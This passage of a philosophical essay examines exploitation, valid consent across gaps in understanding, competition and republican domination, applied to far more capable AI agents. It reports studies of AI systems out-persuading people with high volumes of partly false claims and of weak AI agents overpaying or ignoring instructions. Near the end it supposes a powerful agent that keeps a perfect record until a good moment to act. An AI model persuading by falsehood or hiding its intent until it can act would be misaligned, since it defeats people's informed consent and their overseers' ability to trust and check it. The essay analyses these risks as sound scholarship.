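### When a good deal is still exploitation

A weak party that accepts 5 units out of 100 is better off than if it got nothing. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that one party can still exploit another through a deal that benefits both and that both accept. He mainly asks whether the terms are fair, and suggests comparing them with the price in a competitive market, where nobody can take special advantage of another's desperation. Whether acceptance is valid when one side understands far more than the other is a separate question.

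The law of rescue at sea has long used a similar idea. In a 1903 English case, a tug's master refused to give a rope to a ship in danger unless its captain agreed to pay £1,000. The captain agreed, but the court awarded the tug only £200.

Wertheimer's test is harder to apply when only one agent of its kind exists. If many strong agents wanted meals and only one weak agent could cook, competition would push the price towards 10 tools. If many weak agents could cook for only one strong customer, the price would fall towards 1. A price of 5 therefore looks exploitative in the first market but generous in the second. The test also permits very low pay if labour is worth little. The collapsed wage in Korinek and Suh's model is a competitive wage, so by this standard an employer who paid it would be treating workers fairly, even if they could not live on it.

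Nicholas Vrousalis, in *Exploitation as Domination* (2022), locates the wrong of exploitation in the relationship between the parties rather than in the price. On his view, people exploit others when they enrich themselves by using their power over someone vulnerable. In his example, a man finds someone stuck in a pit and will pull her out only if she agrees to work for him on sweatshop terms. She gains by accepting, but he profits from her helplessness. This explains better than Wertheimer's test why an agent with overwhelming power might exploit people even at the market price. But surgeons also earn their living from people who urgently need them, and Vrousalis has to explain why an ordinary fee is acceptable.

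One reply to both philosophers is that if a person may walk away, offering a deal that both sides prefer can hardly be worse. Wertheimer takes this puzzle seriously. The puzzle doesn't arise for the man at the pit, who ought to help anyway, or for a strong side that would rob the other if there were no deal. In the 95/5 division, the strong side gets 95 because it could seize 90. If it has no right to seize anything, a fair bargain would start from zero for both sides and end at 50 each. Gauthier's theory similarly excludes from the starting point whatever a party gained by making the other worse off. If the strong side has a disagreement point of 60 because other people freely offer it good terms, the resulting 80/20 division is much easier to defend.

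Whether forbidding unfair deals helps the weaker side depends on what the stronger side can get without a deal. Suppose a rule required every deal to give the weak side at least 30. A strong side that could get 60 elsewhere would accept 70, and the weak side would get 10 more than under Nash's division. A strong side able to seize 90 would do that instead, leaving the weak side with nothing, unless the people who made the rule could also stop the seizure.

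## Consent when one side understands far more

The bargaining examples so far assumed that both sides understood the deal. Many liberals rely on the same assumption when they hold that a government is legitimate because people agreed to it. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argues that the first governments arose by consent because people are nearly equal in strength, and even in mental powers before education develops them. No one could command a multitude by natural force alone, so the first people to live under a government must have agreed to obey it.

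Hume infers that people consented to be governed because no single person could have forced a multitude to obey. If one agent could do that by itself, the inference would fail, and people's obedience would not show that they had agreed to anything.

Hume thinks that most governments have long had far more power than the people they rule. Fleets and armies give rulers a force that no individual has by nature, and almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. An "artful and bold man" with an army can master a people a hundred times as numerous as his supporters, partly by violence and partly by "false pretences". Some philosophers replied that people consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume answers that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority, when his only way to leave is to jump into the ocean.

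Hume also remarks that if people always knew their own interest, they would never have submitted to a government without fully discussing and consenting to it. Consent therefore depends on understanding as well as strength. An agent that understands much more than other people may not need to force them, because it can get them to agree, sincerely and in writing, to terms they would reject if they understood them.

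### What a gap in understanding does to consent

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut you open, and your valid consent removes it. Dougherty reports a common view in bioethics that valid consent requires the person asking to disclose the relevant information, and the person answering to understand it, be capable of deciding, decide voluntarily, and actually give consent.

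Disclosure can fail to inform people even when nobody hides anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent forms so long that they hinder understanding. It also describes medical trial volunteers who hear in plain language that they might get a placebo but still overestimate how much the trial will help them.

Philosophers disagree about whether such people have given valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even when a person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to tell her. On some views of this kind, the other side has done enough if it takes reasonable steps to explain. Dougherty's counterexample is a refugee trapped under a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out, with a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic can also wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses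 and kills him first, or prop up the shelter with a beam that would crush his foot. They share no language, so the medic mimes pulling him out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, so Dougherty denies that his consent is valid.

Dougherty's view is more convincing when the gap is very wide. If reasonable effort were enough, an agent whose plans nobody could follow would get the same permission from a baffled "yes" as from an informed one. But because the medic can't get valid consent and doing nothing is dangerous, Dougherty thinks the medic should act in the refugee's best interests. This has the awkward consequence that the more capable party decides what is good for the less capable one, much as in Wikler's argument for paternalism. Most contracts are less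 urgent than a rescue, so if valid consent is impossible, the parties can choose not to make a deal.

Dougherty also thinks that refusing takes less understanding than agreeing. The refugee's thumbs-up isn't enough to justify the medic's moving them, but a thumbs-down might make the move harder to justify. In another example, staff may give anti-nausea medicine to a very drunk patient who asks for it, but it doesn't follow that they may force it on a patient who refuses. People who could no longer validly consent to what a far more capable agent did to them might therefore still be able to veto it.

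Whether someone is capable of deciding can also depend on who designed the decision, as it did for the patient in the hospital that enhanced people built for themselves. Consent can also fail because it isn't voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually count a threat as coercion if it would leave a person who refuses much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. A strong agent might never have to make the threat. A patient whose doctor invites him to join her study may fear that his care will suffer if he declines, even if she never suggests it. If the fear is well founded, medical ethics normally treats his consent as invalid. Someone who depends on an agent she can't understand can't tell whether her fear is well founded.

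Knowing more also lets one side decide what the other gets to choose from. Suppose a company could offer ten insurance plans, worth from 1 to 10 to a customer, and earns 11 minus that amount on each. From the full list she would take the plan worth 10, and the company would earn 1. But the company knows she can get a plan worth 4 elsewhere, so it shows her only the plans worth 3, 4 and 5. She understands all three, nobody lies to her or threatens her, and she picks the plan worth 5, which earns the company 6. Her only protection is her disagreement point, the plan she could get elsewhere.

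It isn't clear that the company has manipulated the customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people commonly think manipulation undermines valid consent, but philosophers dispute what manipulation is. The most influential account, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats it as trickery, which means trying to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks violates the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. The company tricks the customer if it wants her to think these three plans are the best it has. If it doesn't care what she thinks about its other plans, this account may not cover the case. The account also doesn't cover someone who talks people into things with a stream of claims he believes.

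### Persuasion by volume

AI systems can already produce such a stream. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

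Ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points further than the comparison chats did. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after choosing their own topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced for two four-hour sessions against the AI system that had beaten them, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

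The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers held them to human message lengths and typing speeds, and under those limits they did no better than the coached debaters. This is evidence about a gap in speed more than in depth of understanding, and it suggests that slowing the stronger side down might protect people.

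False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. These findings are only correlational, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign true and false claims at random, but they are still evidence against treating a person's feeling of being well informed as a sign that she is.

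When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is less reassuring for contracts than for opinions, because a contract stays binding after the signer has changed her mind. But nobody in these experiments had much to lose, and people may be harder to persuade when they are deciding whether to mortgage a house.

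### When unequal agents bargain for people

A person can also let an AI agent bargain for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. The seller had an estimate of the wholesale price, the buyer had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

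The researchers then compared the same 39 successful deals across different pairings. When dealing with a strong model, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less than a strong seller would have. Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, and several buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. The models are all old now, and because the buyers and sellers had no human clients, the experiment can't show whether a client would have noticed.

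In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had the company's strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, instead.

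For the same item, the stronger agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through the stronger agent and $38 through the weaker one. Clients couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain hard, since this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices.

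After the trading, participants saw their results from all four runs and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They gave the stronger agent's deals an average of 4.05 and the weaker agent's 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but there is less evidence for this than for the disadvantage itself. Only 28 people had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, and 17 of them preferred the stronger model's results. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have come up about a third of the time. The result is consistent with people noticing nothing or being slightly aware of a difference.

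### When courts refuse to enforce a deal

People don't go to court over a loss they haven't noticed. For those who do notice, the law has long had ways to release them from agreements they signed. One is undue influence, which covers agreements a person makes because someone pressured her or abused her trust. In an English case of 1866, a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the man who held them threatened to have the son prosecuted unless the father gave him a mortgage. The father presumably understood the terms well, but the House of Lords upheld the cancellation of the mortgage because of the threat.

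Another is unconscionability, which looks at the terms as well as at how the parties reached them. A leading American case is *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 1965. Ora Williams had bought household goods on instalments from the same shop since 1957. She still owed $164 in April 1962, when she bought a stereo for $514.95. The shop knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the back of the contract listed her income and the name of her social worker. She soon fell behind on her payments, and the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

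The shop relied on a clause in its printed form that spread each payment across everything a customer still owed money on. If Williams's payments had gone to the oldest debts first, another $164 would have made her the owner of everything except the stereo. Under the clause, if the shop divided payments in proportion to each debt, she would still have owed about $124 on the older goods after paying that $164. All the balances would have reached zero together, so a single missed payment put everything at risk. The shop had disclosed these terms only in the sense that they were printed on the form.

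The lower courts ruled for the shop, although one of them condemned its conduct. The D.C. Circuit held that courts could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It said that unconscionability usually involves one party lacking a meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the other. A gross inequality of bargaining power often removes meaningful choice, and fine print that a customer has no reasonable chance of understanding can do the same. In a footnote, the court quoted the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had said in 1901 that courts were increasingly unwilling to interfere with contracts between parties "standing in an equal position".

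The court did not decide whether Williams's own contract was unconscionable, and sent that question back to the trial court. A dissenting judge thought she seemed to have known exactly where she stood, and warned that poor customers might need credit from shops that charged for the risk of lending to them.

This law deals with a gap in understanding between the parties by relying on a judge who can understand what the weaker party missed. An appeals court could easily follow the clause, though a customer would have found it hard. If the stronger party were a far more capable agent, the judge might understand the terms no better than the customer did. Courts also consider whether terms look extreme by the business practices of the time and place, so if every strong agent offered the same harsh terms, those terms would look normal.

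Courts may also require the weaker party to have some special disadvantage. In a 1995 New Zealand case, a couple guaranteed a business loan to their daughter and son-in-law and gave the bank a mortgage over their house. The loan went bad and a lower court set the mortgage aside, but the Court of Appeal restored it because the couple had no material disadvantage or disability. If courts compared people only with other people, an adult of normal ability would have no special disadvantage, however much more the other side understood.

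### Bringing in an adviser

People who can't understand a contract can take it to a lawyer. Similarly, if AI systems become far better than people at writing contracts, other AI systems should be just as good at reading them. If an equally able adviser can restore valid consent, the gap in understanding is dangerous only to people without such an adviser.

Using an adviser works well when the adviser can explain the choice in terms the client understands. Dougherty thinks valid consent requires people to know the major risks and benefits and their alternatives, but not every detail. Some of the philosophers he discusses add that this understanding can come from a source other than the person asking for consent. An adviser could have told Williams that she might lose everything she had bought over four years if she missed one payment. An adviser to the insurance customer could have found the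 plans the company didn't show her. Each woman could then have decided for herself.

Some choices may be too complicated for an adviser to explain in terms the client understands. The adviser can then only recommend an answer, and the client has to trust that the adviser is as able as the other side and is working for her. But she needs an adviser because she can't judge such things herself. Participants in Project Deal rated the weaker agent's deals as fair even though they could see their results from the other runs. A very able adviser could also persuade its client of almost anything, which would leave her exposed to two parties who understood more than she did instead of one. The law holds many human advisers to fiduciary duties, or duties of loyalty to the client, but enforcing them requires somebody who can detect a breach.

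A person can check an adviser to some extent without following its reasoning, by looking at how its past advice turned out or by asking several advisers separately and seeing whether they agree. If each of three advisers has a 10% chance of being wrong or disloyal, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in only 1 in 1,000 cases. If all three run on the same AI model and share its flaws, they could fail together 10% of the time.

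Equal access to good advisers doesn't solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls the most persuasive AI could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if both sides can use it. A company that supplied advisers to both a bank and its customers would be in the same position. Customers therefore have reason to want advisers from suppliers that don't depend on the bank, and those suppliers must be able to build comparably good systems.

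Even perfect advice can't make a choice voluntary. In 2001 the House of Lords decided a group of cases about wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts. It held that independent advice doesn't by itself prove that someone acted freely, because a person can fully understand a deal and still be under another's influence. Williams, too, might have understood the clause and signed anyway if no other shop would give her credit.

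A client can limit how much she has to trust an adviser by letting it reject deals but not accept them for her. A disloyal adviser could then make her miss good deals but couldn't commit her to bad ones. This helps someone who can manage without a deal, but it would do little for the man on Hume's ship, who would drown if he refused.

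## Competition as a limit on power

The man on Hume's ship would have had a better choice if a second ship had been sailing alongside. He could have asked its captain for passage instead of having to overpower his own captain or see through his terms. Competition protects weak people in the same way, because a seller who charges too much loses them to another seller who wants their money. This works without a court, a coalition or skill at bargaining, but it needs a rival who can offer something nearly as good and customers who have something to spend.

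### How rivals hold down a price

Suppose that buyers will take Q units of a product when its price is P = 100 − Q, and that each unit costs 10 to make. A single firm selling q units earns (100 − q − 10)q, which is greatest when q is 45. It therefore charges 55 and earns 2,025. If two such firms each choose how much to produce, given what the other produces, each makes 30 units and the price falls to 40. With n equal firms, the price is

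P = (100 + 10n)/(n + 1),

which gives 19 for nine firms. An extra unit lowers the price of everything on sale, but the firm that makes it bears only its own part of that loss, so firms produce more in total as their number grows. All nine could be far richer and cleverer than any buyer, and the price would still be 19.

Firms compete harder if they set prices instead of quantities. Two firms that each have a cost of 10 per unit would undercut each other until the price was about 10, because customers all buy from the firm with the lower price. If one firm is more efficient, it only has to charge slightly less than its rival's cost to win them all.

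| Rival's cost | Price | Leader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | about 30 | 1,400 |
| 50 | about 50 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 55 | 2,025 |
| No rival | 55 | 2,025 |

A rival with a cost of 60 has no effect on the price, because the leader would charge only 55 even without rivals. Competition stops protecting buyers once the second-best firm's cost reaches the leader's monopoly price, which in this example is five and a half times the leader's cost.

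That ratio is not a general limit. If the leader's cost fell to almost nothing, its monopoly price would be about 50, but a rival with a cost of 40 would still hold the price to 40, even if the leader were a thousand times more efficient. Buyers' protection depends on how well the second-best seller could serve them. They gain nothing if only the leader improves. If the rival's cost is 30, cutting the leader's cost from 10 to 5 leaves the price at 30 and adds 350 to the leader's profit.

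The limit also depends on how badly people need the product. If demand were P = 200 − Q, the monopoly price would be 105, and the rival with a cost of 60 would save buyers 45 on every unit.

The table overstates how well competition limits the leader's price, because the inefficient rival sells nothing and has no reason to stay in business. Suppose it closes and would have to pay to reopen. If it expects the leader to undercut it again, it stays closed and the leader can charge 55. Competition can therefore fail at a much smaller gap than the table shows, unless the rival can return cheaply or has some customers of its own.

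Equal rivals can also stop competing. Two firms could agree to charge 55 and take half of the 2,025 each. A firm that broke the agreement would get the whole 2,025 once, and nothing afterwards if the other retaliated by selling at cost. With δ as the discount factor, keeping the agreement pays if

1,012.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,025,

so δ must be at least 1/2. With nine firms it must be at least 8/9. In the repeated game between a strong and a weak party, patience helped to keep the peace. Here it helps strong parties to cooperate at the expense of weak ones, so a few very long-lived sellers might protect customers less than the same number of impatient ones.

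### Rivalry inside government

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison proposed using rivalry within government to protect citizens from the state. He thought the government's dependence on the people was the main control on it, but experience had shown the need for extra precautions. He wanted the officials in each department to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, a senator who defends the Senate's powers to advance his own career also protects citizens.

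Madison thought the legislature necessarily predominates in a republic, and that no constitution could give every department of government the same power to defend itself. He proposed splitting the legislature into two branches, chosen in different ways, and strengthening the executive. An absolute veto seemed to him an obvious defence for the executive, but he had doubts about it, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that the executive could instead ally with the weaker branch of the legislature.

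In the price example, Madison would split the leading firm and lower its rival's costs. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention could divide Congress before it had any power to object, but nobody has that advantage over an agent that is already the strongest. The departments of government can also collude, as firms can, and they have an obvious reason to do so when one party controls them all.

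Near the end of the essay, Madison argues that in a state of nature "the uncertainty of their condition" leads even stronger individuals to submit to a government that protects everybody, and that powerful factions come to want such a government for the same reason. This is a milder form of Hobbes's argument, and it fails in the same way for a faction that is certain of remaining dominant.

### Whether competition has weakened

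If the best firms have been pulling away from their rivals, prices should have risen relative to costs. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, for publicly traded American firms. Accounts don't show that cost, so the researchers divided each firm's sales by its cost of goods sold and multiplied the result by an estimate of how much output responds to spending on the inputs included in that figure. If 1% more spending raises output by 0.85%, a firm with sales of $150 and cost of goods sold of $100 has a markup of 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275, which means its price is about 28% above the cost of making one more unit.

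On this measure the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. At those markups, something that cost $10 to make would sell for $12.10 in 1980 and $16.10 in 2016. The average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%, so higher overheads don't explain the whole increase in markups. The median firm's markup did not change. A minority of firms with high markups raised them further, and business shifted towards such firms.

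Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the code behind these results dropped 27% of the observations for reasons that the article does not mention. Most of the dropped observations came from firms that did not report selling and administrative costs separately. Ford, Citigroup and UPS, for example, have not always reported them separately. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups, and the difference grew over time, so leaving them out exaggerated the rise in markups.

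With them restored, most of the increase came from finance and insurance, where the data usually count interest as income but not as a cost. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae reached 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016, and existing firms' own markups fell on average.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual pharmaceutical firms had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then excluded the whole pharmaceutical industry and found much the same pattern. Their correction seems strong enough to me that nobody should rely on the rise from 21% to 61% as a measure of the whole economy.

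Measures of concentration, the share of sales that goes to the largest firms, depend heavily on how researchers define a market. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites the economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu as noting that studies of narrowly defined markets find lower or falling concentration. It adds that counting imports lowers the figures further. Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton, writing for the website ProMarket, defend the view that market power has grown for decades, arguing that several kinds of study with different weaknesses reach the same conclusion.

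Both sides in the markup dispute find that sales have moved towards high-markup firms and that the highest markups have risen, though Benkard and colleagues find a rise only about half as large. That fits a widening gap between leading firms and the rest. Customers aren't necessarily worse off, because if a leader's costs fall while its rival's stay at 30, the leader's markup rises but its price stays the same. De Loecker and colleagues accept that the large firms are more productive, but estimate in a companion paper that the overall effect on welfare is negative.

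### Whether early dominance lasts

Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to push wages down and concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands until the system broke down. Goldstein and Salib compare current fears about AI and space resources to that forecast. They point out that wages are now far higher than in Marx's time and political power is more widely spread. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. In their view, owners trade resources to whoever can use them best, and hoarding a resource encourages others to invent a substitute. If market forces are too weak, a democracy can break up the firm.

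The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, after new oilfields had helped competitors reduce its share of the market. U.S. Steel began in 1901 with roughly two-thirds of American steel production, won its own antitrust case in 1920, and continued to lose market share to other steelmakers. U.S. Steel is therefore better evidence that competition can reduce a leading firm's dominance without a break-up. But its rivals could hire similar engineers and build similar furnaces. In the price example, the rivals' costs likewise fell from 60 towards 10. A firm whose main advantage was the ability to improve itself might move ahead faster than anyone could copy it.

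The argument from break-ups depends on the state being stronger than the firm. Standard Oil had lawyers and a great deal of money, but no army, and it obeyed the court's order to break up. The East India Company had an army, which defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and the company was soon collecting the province's taxes. No government in Bengal could have broken it up, but Parliament in London ended its rule in 1858.

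Goldstein and Salib rely on the same assumption when they say that voters would find a private company that owned all AI labour "politically easy to expropriate". That is plausible for a company that needs the state's courts, police and electricity grid, but much less so for one whose systems could defeat the army. They answer that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights help to prevent such dominance.

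This is a case for acting early, so the speed of the law matters. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won five years later. A firm that started with 1% of the state's strength and doubled its relative strength every year would reach 32% by the end of a lawsuit that long, and would overtake the state within another two years. The history of oil and steel doesn't show whether antitrust law could keep up with growth that fast.

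### What competition rewards

Lasting competition might still produce bad results. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose 2025 argument Goldstein and Salib dispute, worries that competition rewards whatever wins power, whether or not it is good. Some of the danger comes from races that every competitor would prefer to avoid. Two countries in an arms race, for example, could both benefit from an agreement to have fewer weapons.

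Carlsmith is more worried about agents whose values give them an advantage. An agent with good values can often copy a ruthless rival's strategy and differ only in how it uses what it gains, but not if the strategy involves lying or destroying the things it wanted to protect. An agent that cares only about growing also has no reason to agree to stop. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a fifth of its gains on things it values and grows by 8%. After a century, the first has more than six times as much as the second.

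The obvious remedy is to prevent such agents from arising, or to limit their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some of this, but he finds the necessary degree of control frightening. Whoever enforced the limits would have to be stronger than all the competitors, so competition would no longer restrain the enforcer.

Goldstein and Salib reply that markets don't need good people. A selfish baker still feeds his customers, because he wants their money. This is a good answer as long as people with decent aims have money to spend. But in the two-agent example, most of the spending power ends up with the agent that wants only to grow, and a well-functioning market would serve that agent's wishes.

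### Efficient markets with AI agents

Goldstein and Salib's case for markets rests partly on the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market is efficient in the same sense as Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle. The proof is by contradiction. If another outcome were better for one person and no worse for the rest, that person's share of it would cost more than they could afford at market prices, and everyone else's share would cost at least what they already spend. The whole outcome would then cost more than everything the economy can supply, which is impossible.

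Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for markets in which AI systems act with some independence. The proof still works, but only if several conditions hold that economists could usually take for granted when machines were just tools:

- Every participant takes prices as given.
- An AI agent that buys for someone chooses what is best for her, or some arrangement such as liability or audits corrects its choices.
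- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for the effect or facing regulation.
- Buyers can verify the quality and origin of what they buy.

The theorem also requires deciding, before trading starts, which AI systems' welfare counts. If a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The leading firm in the price example breaks the first condition because it chooses its price. At a price of 55 it sells only 45 units, although buyers would pay more than the cost of production for almost 45 more.

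Perrier gives a limit on the damage when an AI agent's aims differ from its client's. If the agent's valuation of each option she can afford is within 3 points of hers on a common scale, its choice will be at most 6 points worse for her than her best option. Small errors in an agent's aims therefore cause only small losses, at least where such a limit exists. An agent that can change what its client wants is harder to deal with, because her satisfaction with a purchase is then poor evidence that it was good for her.

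Goldstein and Salib think that AI may make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and monitor contracts. Perrier, by contrast, describes a market in which AI systems produce convincing false certificates faster than anyone can check them, so that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. Which happens probably depends on whether tools for detecting false certificates improve as fast as tools for producing them. If buyers can't tell the goods apart, a seller gains no customers by being honest, and competition from a second seller does little to protect buyers.

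## Domination and the control of more capable rulers

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones have to rely on the seller's honesty. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, hold that people who have to rely on somebody's good behaviour are less free, even if the good behaviour never stops. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican theorist, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a "boss".

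### The kindly master

Pettit's main example is a slave whose gentle master lets him do whatever he wants. Nobody interferes with the slave, so he seems free if freedom is the absence of interference. Pettit argues that the slave is not free, because he acts only with his master's permission. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has reason to watch the master's moods and flatter him. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes the slave as having no legally secured independence, however much latitude the master allows. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) applies the same reasoning to nineteenth-century wives in Britain and America. Some had kind husbands, but law and custom left all husbands wide discretion to use force.

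A person is dominated, as a slave is, when someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. Lovett and Pettit count deceiving someone about her options as interference, along with force, penalties and threats. An agent that understood far more than others could therefore dominate them without being physically stronger.

In Pettit's theory, power does not dominate people who control it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts him on terms he set. If she kept the key for longer because she thought it would do him good, she would dominate him. For Pettit, neither her kindness nor her moral principles would change this, since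 she could abandon either, so the check on her has to come from outside her own will.

The state protects citizens from one another, but this gives it the power to interfere with all of them. Pettit argues that citizens must therefore share control of the state equally. Voting gives each of them an equal influence, but if they could not enforce that influence, they would have it only with the state's permission. They must therefore be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, in extreme cases, revolution.

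Simpson points out that elections are then not strictly necessary. A government might use people's web searches and social media posts to work out what they want as accurately as a vote would, and give everyone's wishes equal weight. If the people were also ready to resist if it stopped doing this, it would meet Pettit's conditions. A far more capable ruler would probably be excellent at working out what people want, but it could also make their readiness to resist irrelevant.

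### Ability, opportunity and impunity

Pettit does not think that a gap in capability always amounts to domination. He says, for example, that the mere possibility of his developing superhuman powers doesn't mean he dominates you. The capacity to interfere has to be "more or less ready to be exercised", so an agent needs the opportunity to interfere as well as the ability. Lovett and Pettit give the example of an armed mugger who has power over you when he finds you alone in a park at night, but not once you are home. Roberts adds further conditions in *Whose Realism*, defining domination as the ability to "mess with" someone persistently and with a reasonable expectation of getting away with it.

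A locksmith, for example, can open almost every front door in town, but his neighbours have no reason to flatter him. He has little opportunity to misuse his skill, because he is near only a few of those doors at any time. He also could not count on getting away with it, because the police would probably suspect him if he robbed a house.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free, so domination and unfreedom must be different. Simpson notes that republicans have an answer if the state can protect people from the giant, as in Lilliput. The same giant might then dominate the people of one country and not those of another.

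Other republicans think that whether power dominates depends on its source. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) defends Dorothea Gädeke's view that the ability to interfere at will is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural imbalance of power. On this view, a slave owner dominates because the legal system backs him, but the mugger does not, because he relies only on a weapon and luck. The giant is harder to classify, because his advantage is lasting but doesn't come from laws or customs.

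A wide gap in capability tends to become domination, though a gap isn't domination by definition. A sufficiently capable agent can create opportunities and avoid punishment. For example, a brilliant locksmith might find a way to be near any door he chose and leave no evidence. A ruler already has the opportunity, since officials and citizens carry out its orders. Rost argues that when an institution dominates people, republicans normally recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. If the domination comes from the capability gap itself, such reforms don't address the cause.

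### How likely interference is

Kramer and Ian Carter argue that liberals can explain the slave's situation without the concept of domination. On their view, the probability that someone will interfere with him reduces his freedom. They also count the combinations of things he can do. He can probably visit a friend, and he can insult his master, but he probably can't insult his master and then visit his friend. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely interference actually is, whereas Pettit thinks it follows from the relationship itself.

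Suppose a master wants to interfere with his slave in 1% of weeks, and always succeeds. A hostile neighbour wants to interfere with a free man in 20% of weeks, but the police stop him 95% of the time. Both men suffer interference in 1% of weeks, so on a simple probability view they are equally free. Republicans see a large difference, because the police usually stop the neighbour when he wants to interfere, and nobody stops the master. Lovett and Pettit do care about probability, but they want protection to work as reliably as possible whenever someone wishes to interfere, however rarely that happens.

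Pettit objects that on the probability view, a slave could make himself freer by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet", since flattery would lower the risk of interference. Carter and Kramer have a good reply: a slave who has to flatter his master can no longer both speak his mind and stay safe. Measuring freedom by counting combinations of options therefore captures much of what Pettit finds objectionable.

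The two views differ most clearly when an agent is overwhelmingly powerful but almost certain to behave well, however people treat it. If the chance that it would ever interfere were 1 in 100,000 a year, Carter and Kramer could call people almost entirely free, while Pettit would still say that the agent dominated them. But people would struggle to find out that the chance was so low. After 40 years without interference, they still couldn't rule out an annual risk of about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of interference during the next 40 years would be 95%.

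Even this calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. An agent waiting for a good moment would have a perfect record until it acted. People who care only about probability therefore have much the same reason as republicans to want outside checks on a very powerful agent. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) allows that the liberal and republican views might reach the same verdicts because the things they describe usually occur together.

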